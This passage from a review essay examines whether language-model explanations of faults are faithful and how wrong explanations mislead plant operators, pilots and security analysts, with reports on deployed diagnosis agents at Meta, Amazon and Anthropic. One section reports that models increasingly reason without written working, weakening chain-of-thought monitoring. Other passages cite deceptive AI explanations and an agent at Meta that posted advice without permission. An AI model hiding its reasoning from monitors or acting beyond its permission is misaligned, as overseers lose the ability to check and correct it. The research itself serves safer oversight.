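| Random word | Qwen 3 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The results for opinions are encouraging for control rooms, where a model may read several people's views before it gives its own. Before training, the models' explanations almost never reflected the influence of an opinion. However, what the models learned about random words hardly carried over to other tasks. Training on one kind of insertion, random words or opinions, also did little for the other. The clearest gain was Llama's, to 0.178, but the paper's text and results table differ on which kind Llama was trained on.

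A simpler form of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They became much better at this, but when asked to explain the decision, they often still wrote that the word had not affected it. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will mention an influence in its explanation just because it can identify one when asked directly.

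Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when the model judged that the insertion had no influence, and Cheah and colleagues warn that this may remove context people need for oversight. They determined each insertion's influence once, from the model's decisions before training. If training changed those decisions, the scores partly describe the old model. They did not measure whether the decisions changed or whether the trained models still answered as accurately, which a plant would have to know before using one.

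### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Researchers disagree about whether such tests measure faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank argued in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) that many only check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Cheah and colleagues accept that a model's behaviour is only indirect evidence of its internal process.

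Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. One reason they give is that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a changed decision may be due to chance. Matton and colleagues largely avoided this problem by collecting 50 answers per question. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per input, so chance probably accounts for some of the failures they counted.

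Another reason is that models react to trivial changes in wording. Removing a comma can alter an answer, so if an engineer deletes the supervisor's line from the log and the recommendation changes, the engineer can't be sure whether the cause was the missing opinion or the edit itself. The engineer could get a baseline by making several harmless edits of the same length and counting how often the recommendation changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a model may ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still classify a text's sentiment after a tester removes every word that expresses it. This is a problem for tests that rank inputs by importance, but, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, it also counts against any explanation that cited those words.

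Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection, that many earlier tests rely on tricking the model or catching it in a reasoning error, and both happen less often with better models. Such tests gradually stop detecting unfaithful explanations, whether or not explanations have become more faithful. They also object to random insertions, which produce sentences nobody would write, and use real records instead.

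Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour than explanations written by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger. They attribute this to privileged self-knowledge, whereas Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that models have any knowledge of their own decisions. The result could also arise without introspection, because the same habits shape a model's explanation and its next decision.

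Consistency alone is useful to an operator. If a model cites the cooling flow and its advice reliably changes with the flow reading, the operator knows which instrument the advice depends on. But this holds only for conditions like those tested, and a serious fault may produce readings outside that range. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that in high-stakes settings models should give arguments for and against each option and leave the decision to a person. They still consider faithfulness necessary, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

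### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a monitoring program can read it for signs of the real reason. This check is becoming less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six.

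OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in model design and to better *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It also reports that later training can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. One of the design changes is looping, in which a model repeats part of its computation before producing each word. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that the length of the written reasoning did not explain how monitorability changed with the number of loops. A long account of a fault may therefore omit the step that determined the model's decision.

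*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that other training had made harder to monitor, and in ordinary models it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. Reasoning can be informative about a decision without having produced it, as with the halved flow and the supervisor's note, so an engineer would still need to change the inputs and run the model again. That test uses only inputs and decisions, and it works whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

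## Experiments on people who receive wrong explanations

Technical studies of generated explanations mostly assume that a fluent wrong explanation misleads its reader. Raval and colleagues acknowledge that their grid study depends heavily on this assumption and that they did not test it. Other researchers have tested parts of it, sometimes on pilots or security analysts but more often on students and paid online volunteers.

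A wrong explanation can lead an operator to take a wrong action, lose time, or form a wrong mental model, which is a false picture of how the plant works. Suppose the pressure in a distillation column is rising because of a blocked vent, but the operator reads that the condenser has lost its cooling water. An operator who believes this may start the standby water pump while the pressure keeps rising. One who first checks the water flow and finds it normal loses time. If the pressure later falls on its own, an operator who believed the explanation may never learn about the vent, and may keep treating the same readings as a sign of lost cooling even when no computer is giving advice.

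### Operators and wrong advice

Automation bias, or relying too heavily on automated systems, can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not report it (an *omission error*) or to follow a wrong instruction (a *commission error*).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. As Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students worked through simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

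The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students with the aid followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one student followed none. The students thought the aid's instructions were right 82 percent of the time, but they were right 94 percent of the time, so too much faith in the aid can't fully explain these errors. Overall, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

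In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something failed in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings. The first time the aid was wrong, 18 of 42 students ordered the wrong repair. Of 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

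Of the 18 students who missed the error, seven had not looked at the readings that showed the diagnosis was wrong. The other 11 had opened all of those readings but spent no longer than usual on each, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after each student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and five of these had opened all the readings needed to check it. Four of the five could not report the readings correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Requiring operators to check the instruments before acting would not have helped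 the other four, who had opened the readings without taking them in.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found a similar effect when they tested airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. When describing their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but which had not been there.

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a study of advice that came with a reason. Thirty airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to change a flight's route because of bad weather. The computer suggested a route straight away to ten of them, another ten could ask for suggestions, and the last ten had to draw their own routes.

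In one case, the program's first suggested route passed between two large thunderstorms. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not account for the possibility that the storms would grow and merge. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received this route chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and one of the ten who drew their own routes. With such small groups, the difference could be due to chance.

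The pilots who received the route automatically also learned that the computer had looked for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation. This reason was faithful to the decision, but it left out the assumption that made the route dangerous. An operator in the greenhouse faces the same problem when an explanation cites a forecast but omits that the forecast may be wrong. Layton and colleagues didn't test the route without the reason, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reason made the pilots more willing to accept the route.

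Of the ten pilots who received the computer's route automatically, nine worked out detailed alternatives in other directions. Several of them considered a safer western route but rejected it only because the forecast included moderate turbulence near its end. They then went back to the computer's route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them later told the researchers that he would prefer the western route.

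Good suggestions improved the pilots' choices. In another case, a northern route had tailwinds, while a southern one had headwinds and took about eight minutes longer. Of the 20 pilots with access to computer suggestions, 19 went north. Four of the 10 without them went south.

### Security analysts and written justifications

The closest evidence on incident response comes from computer security. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), Microsoft tested its own AI agent on 167 professional analysts. Each analyst had to decide which of 25 emails reported by employees were malicious. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with its written justification, while a control group of 52 received no help.

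The agent made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. He labelled malicious emails as harmless and attached a generic justification that suited the content. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 came with the justification for a real Microsoft 365 email. He made sure no detail in the justification obviously conflicted with the email.

Analysts with the agent missed 46 percent of these malicious emails, compared with 17 percent in the control group. But when Bono labelled harmless emails as malicious, the two groups were wrong about equally often (54 and 48 percent). The analysts had good reason to treat the verdicts differently, because they knew that about 95 percent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were right, compared with 80 percent of its "malicious" ones, and they earned four times as many points for catching a malicious email as for clearing a harmless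 one. If plant operators behave the same way, a wrong explanation of why nothing needs doing may be more dangerous than a wrong explanation of an alarm.

The analysts' readiness to agree with the agent also helped them. When it correctly called an email harmless, 86 percent of their answers were right, compared with 65 percent in the control group. Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails the agent has cleared, since they would mostly agree with it anyway. Skipping this review would save a lot of time, but analysts would then catch none of the agent's misses, whereas those who had the agent in the experiment caught more than half of the planted ones.

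The trial doesn't show how much the written justification contributed. Analysts saw the verdict on the main screen, and some may never have opened the file.

On-call engineers may be more careful with commands than these analysts were with verdicts. *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on a diagnosis tool for cloud incidents, describes engineers who verify each command before running it. But the evaluation involved six engineers from one team, judging their own organisation's tool, and did not test how they respond to a wrong explanation.

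### What an explanation adds to advice

A person who follows a wrong diagnosis may have believed the explanation or may have read only the diagnosis. To distinguish these cases, researchers give everyone the same diagnosis but give only some of them an explanation.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 320 people recruited online. Participants read a description of a student or an adult and predicted whether the student would pass a class or whether the adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in about 70 percent of cases. Some participants got no explanation, while others read one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

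People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their answers were no more accurate. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues found that this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. More persuasive wording didn't raise reliance further. The most persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off. The explanations were of similar length in all three styles, so the experiment doesn't show how longer explanations would affect people.

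Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose a task that participants could not check themselves. High school graduates judged whether a model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 participants each saw different material with the answers. The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that each group accepted. Its last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

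| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by five. They conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. This is stronger than the figures support, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and the five-point rise could easily be chance. They also measured *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The group with no explanation had the highest rate, 47 percent, and Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants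 knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also found that explanations had little effect on whether people detected errors. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference well within what chance could produce. Explanations made people follow right advice more often, but this effect was not clearly different from the effect on wrong advice, so the experiment is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Palod and colleagues note that Bansal and colleagues found in 2021, with an older kind of AI system, that explanations increased agreement whether or not the system was right.

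If explanations make people more willing to accept any advice, the explanations' effect depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose an explanation makes an operator ten percentage points more likely to accept a diagnosis, right or wrong. Over 100 incidents in which the diagnosis is right 90 times, the operator will accept nine more right diagnoses and one more wrong one. If the diagnosis is right only 50 times, the operator will accept five more of each. Even in the first case, the explanations could do more harm than good if acting on the one wrong diagnosis trips the plant.

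In all these experiments, the advice and the explanation were right or wrong together. But an explanation can also give the wrong cause for good advice, as "cooling saves energy" does in the greenhouse. *Can You Explain That?* (2019) studied the quality of explanations in a game where people tried to identify an image with a computer's help. Players did better with explanations overall, but did worse when the explanations were incorrect. The researchers sorted the explanations by rated correctness afterwards, so difficult images may have caused both the bad explanations and the bad guesses.

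Deliberately false explanations, which Danry and colleagues studied in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), can be especially convincing. Maes, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems*, attribute this to the fact that language models can produce logically coherent justifications for incorrect information. A narrator in a control room isn't instructed to deceive, but it can produce the same kind of justification by accident.

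### Fluent text and expert readers

People find fluent explanations convincing. In an experiment by Martens and colleagues (2025), cited by Marusich and colleagues, a language model turned the output of standard explanation methods into stories. General readers found the stories more convincing than the original output in about nine out of ten cases. In one of the comparisons, their understanding of the AI model also tended to improve greatly, so fluency is valuable when the content is right.

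Readers have trouble noticing when an explanation is wrong. According to Palod and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw only one explanation rated an unfaithful one as no less trustworthy than a genuine one. Operators usually see only one too, since a control room display shows a single explanation of each event and nothing to compare it with.

People with expertise in AI may judge the accuracy of generated explanations more critically than lay people do. Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, asked 20 people to rate answers to questions about an AI system's predictions of loan approval or diabetes risk. Each question had one answer from a fixed template and one from a language model. Overall, the raters found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful.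 Lay raters also found them more accurate than the template answers, but raters with expertise in AI found them less accurate.

The experts did not agree on where the errors were, so this result is weak evidence that experts catch errors that lay people miss. Even among the three most consistent experts, agreement on factual accuracy was only 0.02, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts may have been more suspicious of language models without being better at finding their mistakes. Their expertise was also in AI, whereas an operator would use knowledge of the plant to judge an explanation of a fault.

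### Beliefs that outlast the advice

A wrong mental model is harder to measure than a wrong action because researchers have to test people again after removing the advice. Maes and colleagues point out that even a true statement can create one. They count an explanation as truthful in the broad sense only if its framing also avoids giving the user an incorrect mental model. "A faulty disk brought down checkout," even if true, could fail that standard by leading an engineer to conclude wrongly that checkout reads from the disk directly.

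Spitzer and colleagues call this harm "the misinformation effect of explanations" in the subtitle of *Don't be Fooled*, a paper on people working with AI. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed what people believed about misinformation, so false explanations can affect beliefs as well as choices. Operators' beliefs about how their plant works may be more resistant because they have years of experience with it, or less resistant if they have never seen the fault before.

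In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people classified images with the help of an AI system. Explanations considerably improved their performance while they had the system's help, but also led them to copy its wrong predictions. They did not notably improve people's long-term knowledge. If correct explanations of images have so little lasting effect, a single incorrect one may do little lasting damage. This inference doesn't extend to an operator who reads the same wrong cause every week.

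Some explanations teach the people who read them. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made. For example, an operator who expects a pump failure would read why the readings point to the heat exchanger instead. Because such an explanation addresses the operator's reasoning, it is useful if it is right, but if it is wrong it may be particularly effective at replacing a correct belief with a false one.

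The false memories in Manzey and colleagues' experiment can also lead to a wrong mental model. A student who remembered a normal nitrogen flow had a false memory of the incident as well as a wrong diagnosis. In a plant, an operator might report such a memory to the next shift or to the engineers who investigate the fault.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students also diagnosed faults without the aid after having used it. They were as accurate as before they had used it, and faster. But nearly all the aid's diagnoses had been right, so this shows that the students kept their skill but doesn't show that they were immune to false beliefs.

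### Lost time

In Manzey and colleagues' simulation, a student who believed a wrong diagnosis lost time. Every repair took a minute, during which the student had to control the affected oxygen or nitrogen supply by hand. A wrong repair order left the fault in place, so the student had to continue manual control until the right repair was complete. When the diagnosis was right, students with an aid identified faults faster than those without one.

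Explanations can also slow decisions. Marusich and colleagues found that people took much longer to respond after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, although response times varied widely. The extra time didn't make their answers more accurate. The text appeared word by word, and timing started only when it was complete, so the response times exclude the time people spent reading as it appeared.

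In Bono's trial, analysts with the agent took an average of 51 seconds per email and the control group took 57, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent mainly changed how analysts divided their time. Those who had it spent 53 percent more of their time on malicious emails.

These measurements mostly concern a single decision on a screen. An operator who sends a technician to the wrong pump would likely lose far more time, and how much depends on the plant as much as on the explanation.

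### When explanations help

Not every study finds that explanations make people rely too much on AI. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues published *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. *In Search of Verifiability*, published the same year, has the subtitle "Explanations Rarely Enable Complementary Performance", meaning that people with explained advice rarely do better than either the person or the AI alone. The results probably differ partly because some explanations take longer to check than others. An operator can check the greenhouse's sunny forecast by looking out of the window, but may need an hour to check an explanation that one of 50 services slowed another.

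People check less when it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. In the study by Manzey and colleagues, students opened 98 percent of the necessary readings for the simplest faults and 91 percent for the most complex ones, which also required them to intervene in the system. An explanation that identifies the reading that would prove it wrong, and shows that reading next to the text, should therefore be safer than one that only gives reasons for its conclusion.

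An explanation can also help people when its weaknesses are visible. Palod and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions by Kim and colleagues (unrelated to the cloud study) in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. In the image game, players without explanations blindly trusted the computer's wrong answers, while those with explanations asked follow-up questions and could succeed with only a few correct explanations.

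In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants were least likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw arguments for and against it. These arguments helped most when participants were not confident they could solve the problem, while those familiar with the problem did better with the model's reasoning or a summary. This gives some support to Herrewijnen and colleagues' proposal that models should present both sides in high-stakes settings, but the advantage of 11 percentage points over a one-sided argument is uncertain with groups of this size.

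Another common proposal is to ask people to decide before they see the advice. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think analytically before they accept an AI system's suggestion. The survey *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) predicts that such methods will reduce excessive trust. But in the study of contrastive explanations, over-reliance was nearly the same whether people saw the explanation immediately (0.58) or only after making their own decision (0.59).

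Feedback on whether decisions were right may matter more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that people working with AI tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when they received both explanations and feedback. With explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This is a correlation across different experiments, and Marusich and colleagues' participants received feedback after every decision without becoming more accurate. Operators often get feedback late, when a technician opens the pump, or not at all if the fault clears by itself.

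Seeing an aid fail may be the most useful feedback. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, half of the students had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The students who had seen the early failure slowly regained trust as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking nearly all the necessary readings. A plant could therefore include convincing wrong explanations in operators' simulator training.

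### From students and volunteers to trained operators

Experiments on lay people may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies that did and did not find this bias. Many of those that found it used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly, and the survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. Three studies in which experts did a task like their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, and the four studies that found no bias all had experts doing suitable tasks.

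In Bono's trial, the agent's wrong all-clears raised professional analysts' error rate by 29 percentage points, even though the task was part of their work and their pay depended on accuracy. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the wrong diagnosis raised engineering students' error rate by 36 percentage points. Manzey and colleagues also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. When the computer identified the icing wrongly, pilots did worse than with no help, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice was wrong. The effect was stronger when the computer also recommended a response.

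Years of experience do not reliably predict who will resist being misled. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer disagreed. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' experience and their performance. In Bono's trial, analysts with no more than a year's experience caught a higher share of the malicious emails than senior analysts did, by eight or nine percentage points, probably because junior analysts do more of this work every day. Recent practice at the specific task may therefore protect people better than seniority. If so, operators may be less protected against rare faults, which none of them practises handling often.

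Feeling responsible may also help. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. They also tried to create that feeling by making some pilots accountable, but this had no significant effect, so a notice that the operator remains responsible may not change much.

Control-room operators have independent instruments, colleagues and written procedures, whereas Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't verify the answers. But operators may have to deal with dozens of alarms at once. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed findings on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

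The experiments are also short. A long run of right diagnoses might make people careless. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between students who had seen five right diagnoses before the wrong one and those who had seen 20, but both runs fitted into a single day, while an operator may work with a system for months before its first serious mistake.

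## Reports from systems in use

Operators who work with the same system for months may learn when to distrust its explanations, or they may stop checking them. A one-day experiment can't show which happens, but a company that uses such a system every day could. Meta, Amazon and Anthropic have published accounts of language models diagnosing faults in their own software. These accounts cover accuracy and time saved more than what engineers did after reading a wrong explanation. None of them comes from the control room of a power grid, a nuclear plant or a telephone network.

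### Diviner at Meta

Meta uses a root cause analysis system called Diviner in its infrastructure for ranking and recommending content. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026), who are engineers at Meta, report in *Diviner* that the system has supported several thousand incidents.

Diviner works in four stages. In *Encode*, software condenses past incidents into short summaries, and the engineers who own each service write down the checks they would make. In *Execute*, a lead agent plans the investigation of a new incident, sends worker agents to collect data, and changes the plan as results arrive. In *Evaluate*, after the incident, another model compares the saved investigation with the cause responders settled on. In *Adapt*, recurring gaps lead to proposed changes in the stored checks, which take effect only after a test on old incidents and approval by the owner.

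Every claim has to cite evidence that a responder can retrieve. Each evidence record includes the source, the period covered and whether the query worked. A search that finds no errors counts against a hypothesis only if it ran properly on the right service and period, so a search that timed out is not evidence either way. This rule is meant to stop models from treating missing data as a sign of health, a mistake that Lu and colleagues often found in cloud tests. Past incidents can be used to suggest a cause, but the evidence for it must come from the current incident.

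A review agent checks a conclusion against the evidence before a person sees it, and turns unsupported claims into questions to investigate. If time runs out, Diviner gives a partial assessment that lists the gaps.

Responders decide what to do about the incident, and Diviner's agents have no tools for changing the systems they investigate. Diviner therefore cannot act on its own wrong explanation, but a responder may believe the explanation and act on it. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a responder will keep looking if Diviner reports that it has no answer, but that a convincing answer without support can send the responder to the wrong place and prolong the incident.

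Diviner identified the exact cause in 45 percent of scored cases and gave a useful direction, such as the right subsystem, in 60 percent. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many responders in the other 40 percent received a confident wrong cause and how many were told the cause was unknown, a difference that matters a great deal to an operator. They also don't report how often a wrong explanation misled anyone.

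The third published score, *groundedness*, averaged 80 percent. It measures how well the cited evidence supports the claims and the steps of the investigation. Ghosh and colleagues point out that it is not the share of reports free of unsupported statements, so most reports could contain at least one such statement even with an average of 80 percent. A well-supported claim can still be false if the agent chose the wrong query or misread a valid result.

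Diviner found the exact cause in 55 percent of infrastructure, hardware and network failures but only 25 percent of failures due to experiments, in which Meta tries out a change on some users. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low figure to missing data about which users had the change and when, without which an agent can't tell whether a change caused the failure or merely coincided with it. Average groundedness was 80 percent for the infrastructure failures and between 61 and 74 percent in the seven other listed categories. Together these categories would average less than 80 percent, so the overall average of 80 percent must either cover a different set of cases or include higher-scoring categories missing from the list.

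An AI judge produced all these scores. Two experts independently scored a sample to check the judge, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it. The scores cover only incidents with a usable review, so they leave out incidents whose cause nobody established. The correct answers come from records that responders reviewed, and some of those responders had presumably read Diviner's explanation during the incident. If they accepted a wrong cause from it and wrote that cause into the review, the judge would count Diviner as right.

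In a controlled comparison, Ghosh and colleagues ran Claude on past incidents with and without the rest of Diviner, including its evidence rules. Diviner raised the average score for the exact cause by 11 percentage points. Groundedness was three points lower with Diviner, a difference that could be chance, so this test is not evidence that the rules made Claude's claims better supported. The version Meta uses scored 11 points higher on groundedness than Claude alone, but it differs in other ways too.

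Teams that had added their own checks to Diviner resolved incidents about 52 percent faster with its help than without it, while teams that had not were 0 to 10 percent faster. The assisted incidents may have been easier or better staffed, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. An incident counted as assisted if someone had started Diviner, whether or not anyone used its explanation.

### Engineers' corrections and ratings

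Anthropic's engineers use its language model, Claude, to investigate failures of the service that runs Claude. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, one of these engineers, describes an error Claude has made repeatedly.

The service stores intermediate results in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess a whole conversation for each new word. If it loses the cache, it suddenly has to reprocess many conversations. On Palcuie's graphs, requests to the processing servers double at the moment errors appear. When asked what happened, Claude would answer that request volume had increased and that the team needed more servers. The increase was real, but losing the cache had caused it. An engineer who believed the explanation would add servers and might never look at the cache.

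Palcuie corrected Claude on this six or seven times. A note in its standing instructions helps with this failure, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation and causation in other situations. He also thinks Claude's explanation would immediately sway a new team member, whereas he has seen the same outage too often to ignore the cache.

In another of Palcuie's cases, some requests to Claude were failing with server errors on New Year's Eve. Claude traced the errors to a bug in image processing, then noticed that the failing requests it examined each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them, part of a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same period. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a software bug and stopped there. One engineer's examples aren't enough to estimate how often either kind of result occurs, but in these cases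 the same tool both stopped one step short of the cause and went a step further than an expert would have.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon team's agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, the company's AI coding product. Every claim the agent posts links to the query that produced it. The agent's instructions include past corrections by engineers, and Somarouthu mentions "hundreds of corrections against thousands of completed runs".

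The number of stored corrections is not an error rate and may undercount mistakes, because the team stores each correction once, even if the mistake recurs, and engineers can correct only the mistakes they notice. If engineers corrected 10 percent of explanations but noticed only half of the wrong ones, 20 percent would be wrong. Storing corrections also creates a new source of error, because a false correction could affect every later investigation. The program that collected them once accepted whatever text was pending.

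In Somarouthu's main example, the agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to diagnose responses that were stalling partway through. It attributed the stalls to "either a production bug or capacity scaling". The post describes every competing hypothesis as ruled out, yet these two causes call for different actions, and the on-call engineer still had to choose between them. Leaving both causes open is better than picking the wrong one, but a count of completed diagnoses would not distinguish this explanation from one that had identified the cause.

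Microsoft has also deployed a diagnosis system called RCACopilot. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), the system predicts general categories of cause rather than precise diagnoses and depends on procedures that people write by hand. A correct category may be enough to call in the right team but not to choose a repair.

Knowledge of a company's own systems seems to matter in small companies as well as at Meta. A two-person operations team at STCLab reports that its runbooks, the written procedures for handling each kind of alert, mattered more than the choice of model (CNCF, 2026). This agrees with Gopal and Krishnan's finding that rules about a particular system helped most.

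Engineers at Westermo, a Swedish maker of network devices, have rated a language model's explanations of failed tests, though not of live operations. The company tests its products every night. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 explain two real test failures, each once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Six employees rated the four reports and then discussed them for 80 minutes.

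The employees disagreed widely, and their ratings ran from the lowest possible to the highest on five of the six questions, including perceived correctness, usefulness and trust. The single agent's report did better on one failure and the team's report did better on the other. Such ratings measure how plausible a report seems rather than how accurate it is.

In discussion, participants said the list of relevant log entries was among the most valuable parts of the report because it directed them to the right logs before they had accepted or rejected the stated cause. A report could therefore help them even if its conclusion was wrong. They found the model's reasoning steps unnatural and were willing to have that section hidden at first. They also found the model's stated confidence hard to interpret. Wrong timestamps in the evidence sometimes made the log entries difficult to find.

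Participants in the study by Jansson and colleagues also warned that a wrong conclusion could keep steering an investigation after they had put the report aside. One said that if a report calls something normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". The study did not measure this effect, so it is the participants' expectation rather than an observed loss of time. In Bono's trial with security analysts, false all-clears did more damage than false alarms.

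*Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026), by researchers at VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes projects closer to plant operations, in which people work with robots, sensors and language models. The researchers warn that invented output can erode operators' trust and compromise decisions that people and machines share. They aim to show how system design can incorporate known safeguards. The paper is evidence that companies can build systems with these safeguards, but it does not show how often operators would still read a false cause.

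### Wrong advice followed by wrong actions

In two incidents in 2026, engineers acted on wrong advice from an AI agent. Neither incident shows that a causal explanation persuaded the engineer.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports that Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March. In one of the incidents Amazon reviewed, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say which incident this was.

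Requiring every claim to cite a source would not have been enough here, because the tool could have cited the wiki page, which was real but outdated. Diviner's requirement of current evidence protects better, but only when the advice concerns something an agent can measure.

Accounts of the cause differ. According to the Financial Times, an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI", because the company's systems had allowed a user error to have too broad an impact. As with Gmail's late deliveries, several accounts can be right, since better limits might have contained the error and correct advice might have prevented it. But a company that writes its own incident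 record chooses which cause to list, and a count of AI-related incidents by official cause would omit this one.

The other incident was at Meta. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. Meta left the action to a human, as it does with Diviner, but the employee followed the agent's advice. This made large amounts of data visible for about two hours to engineers who had no right to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026).

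Both incidents became public through journalists. If an engineer reads a wrong explanation, spends 20 minutes on the wrong service and then finds the fault, nothing breaks, so there is no reason to file a report. Such near misses are probably far more common than outages, but their number can't be estimated from two known incidents.

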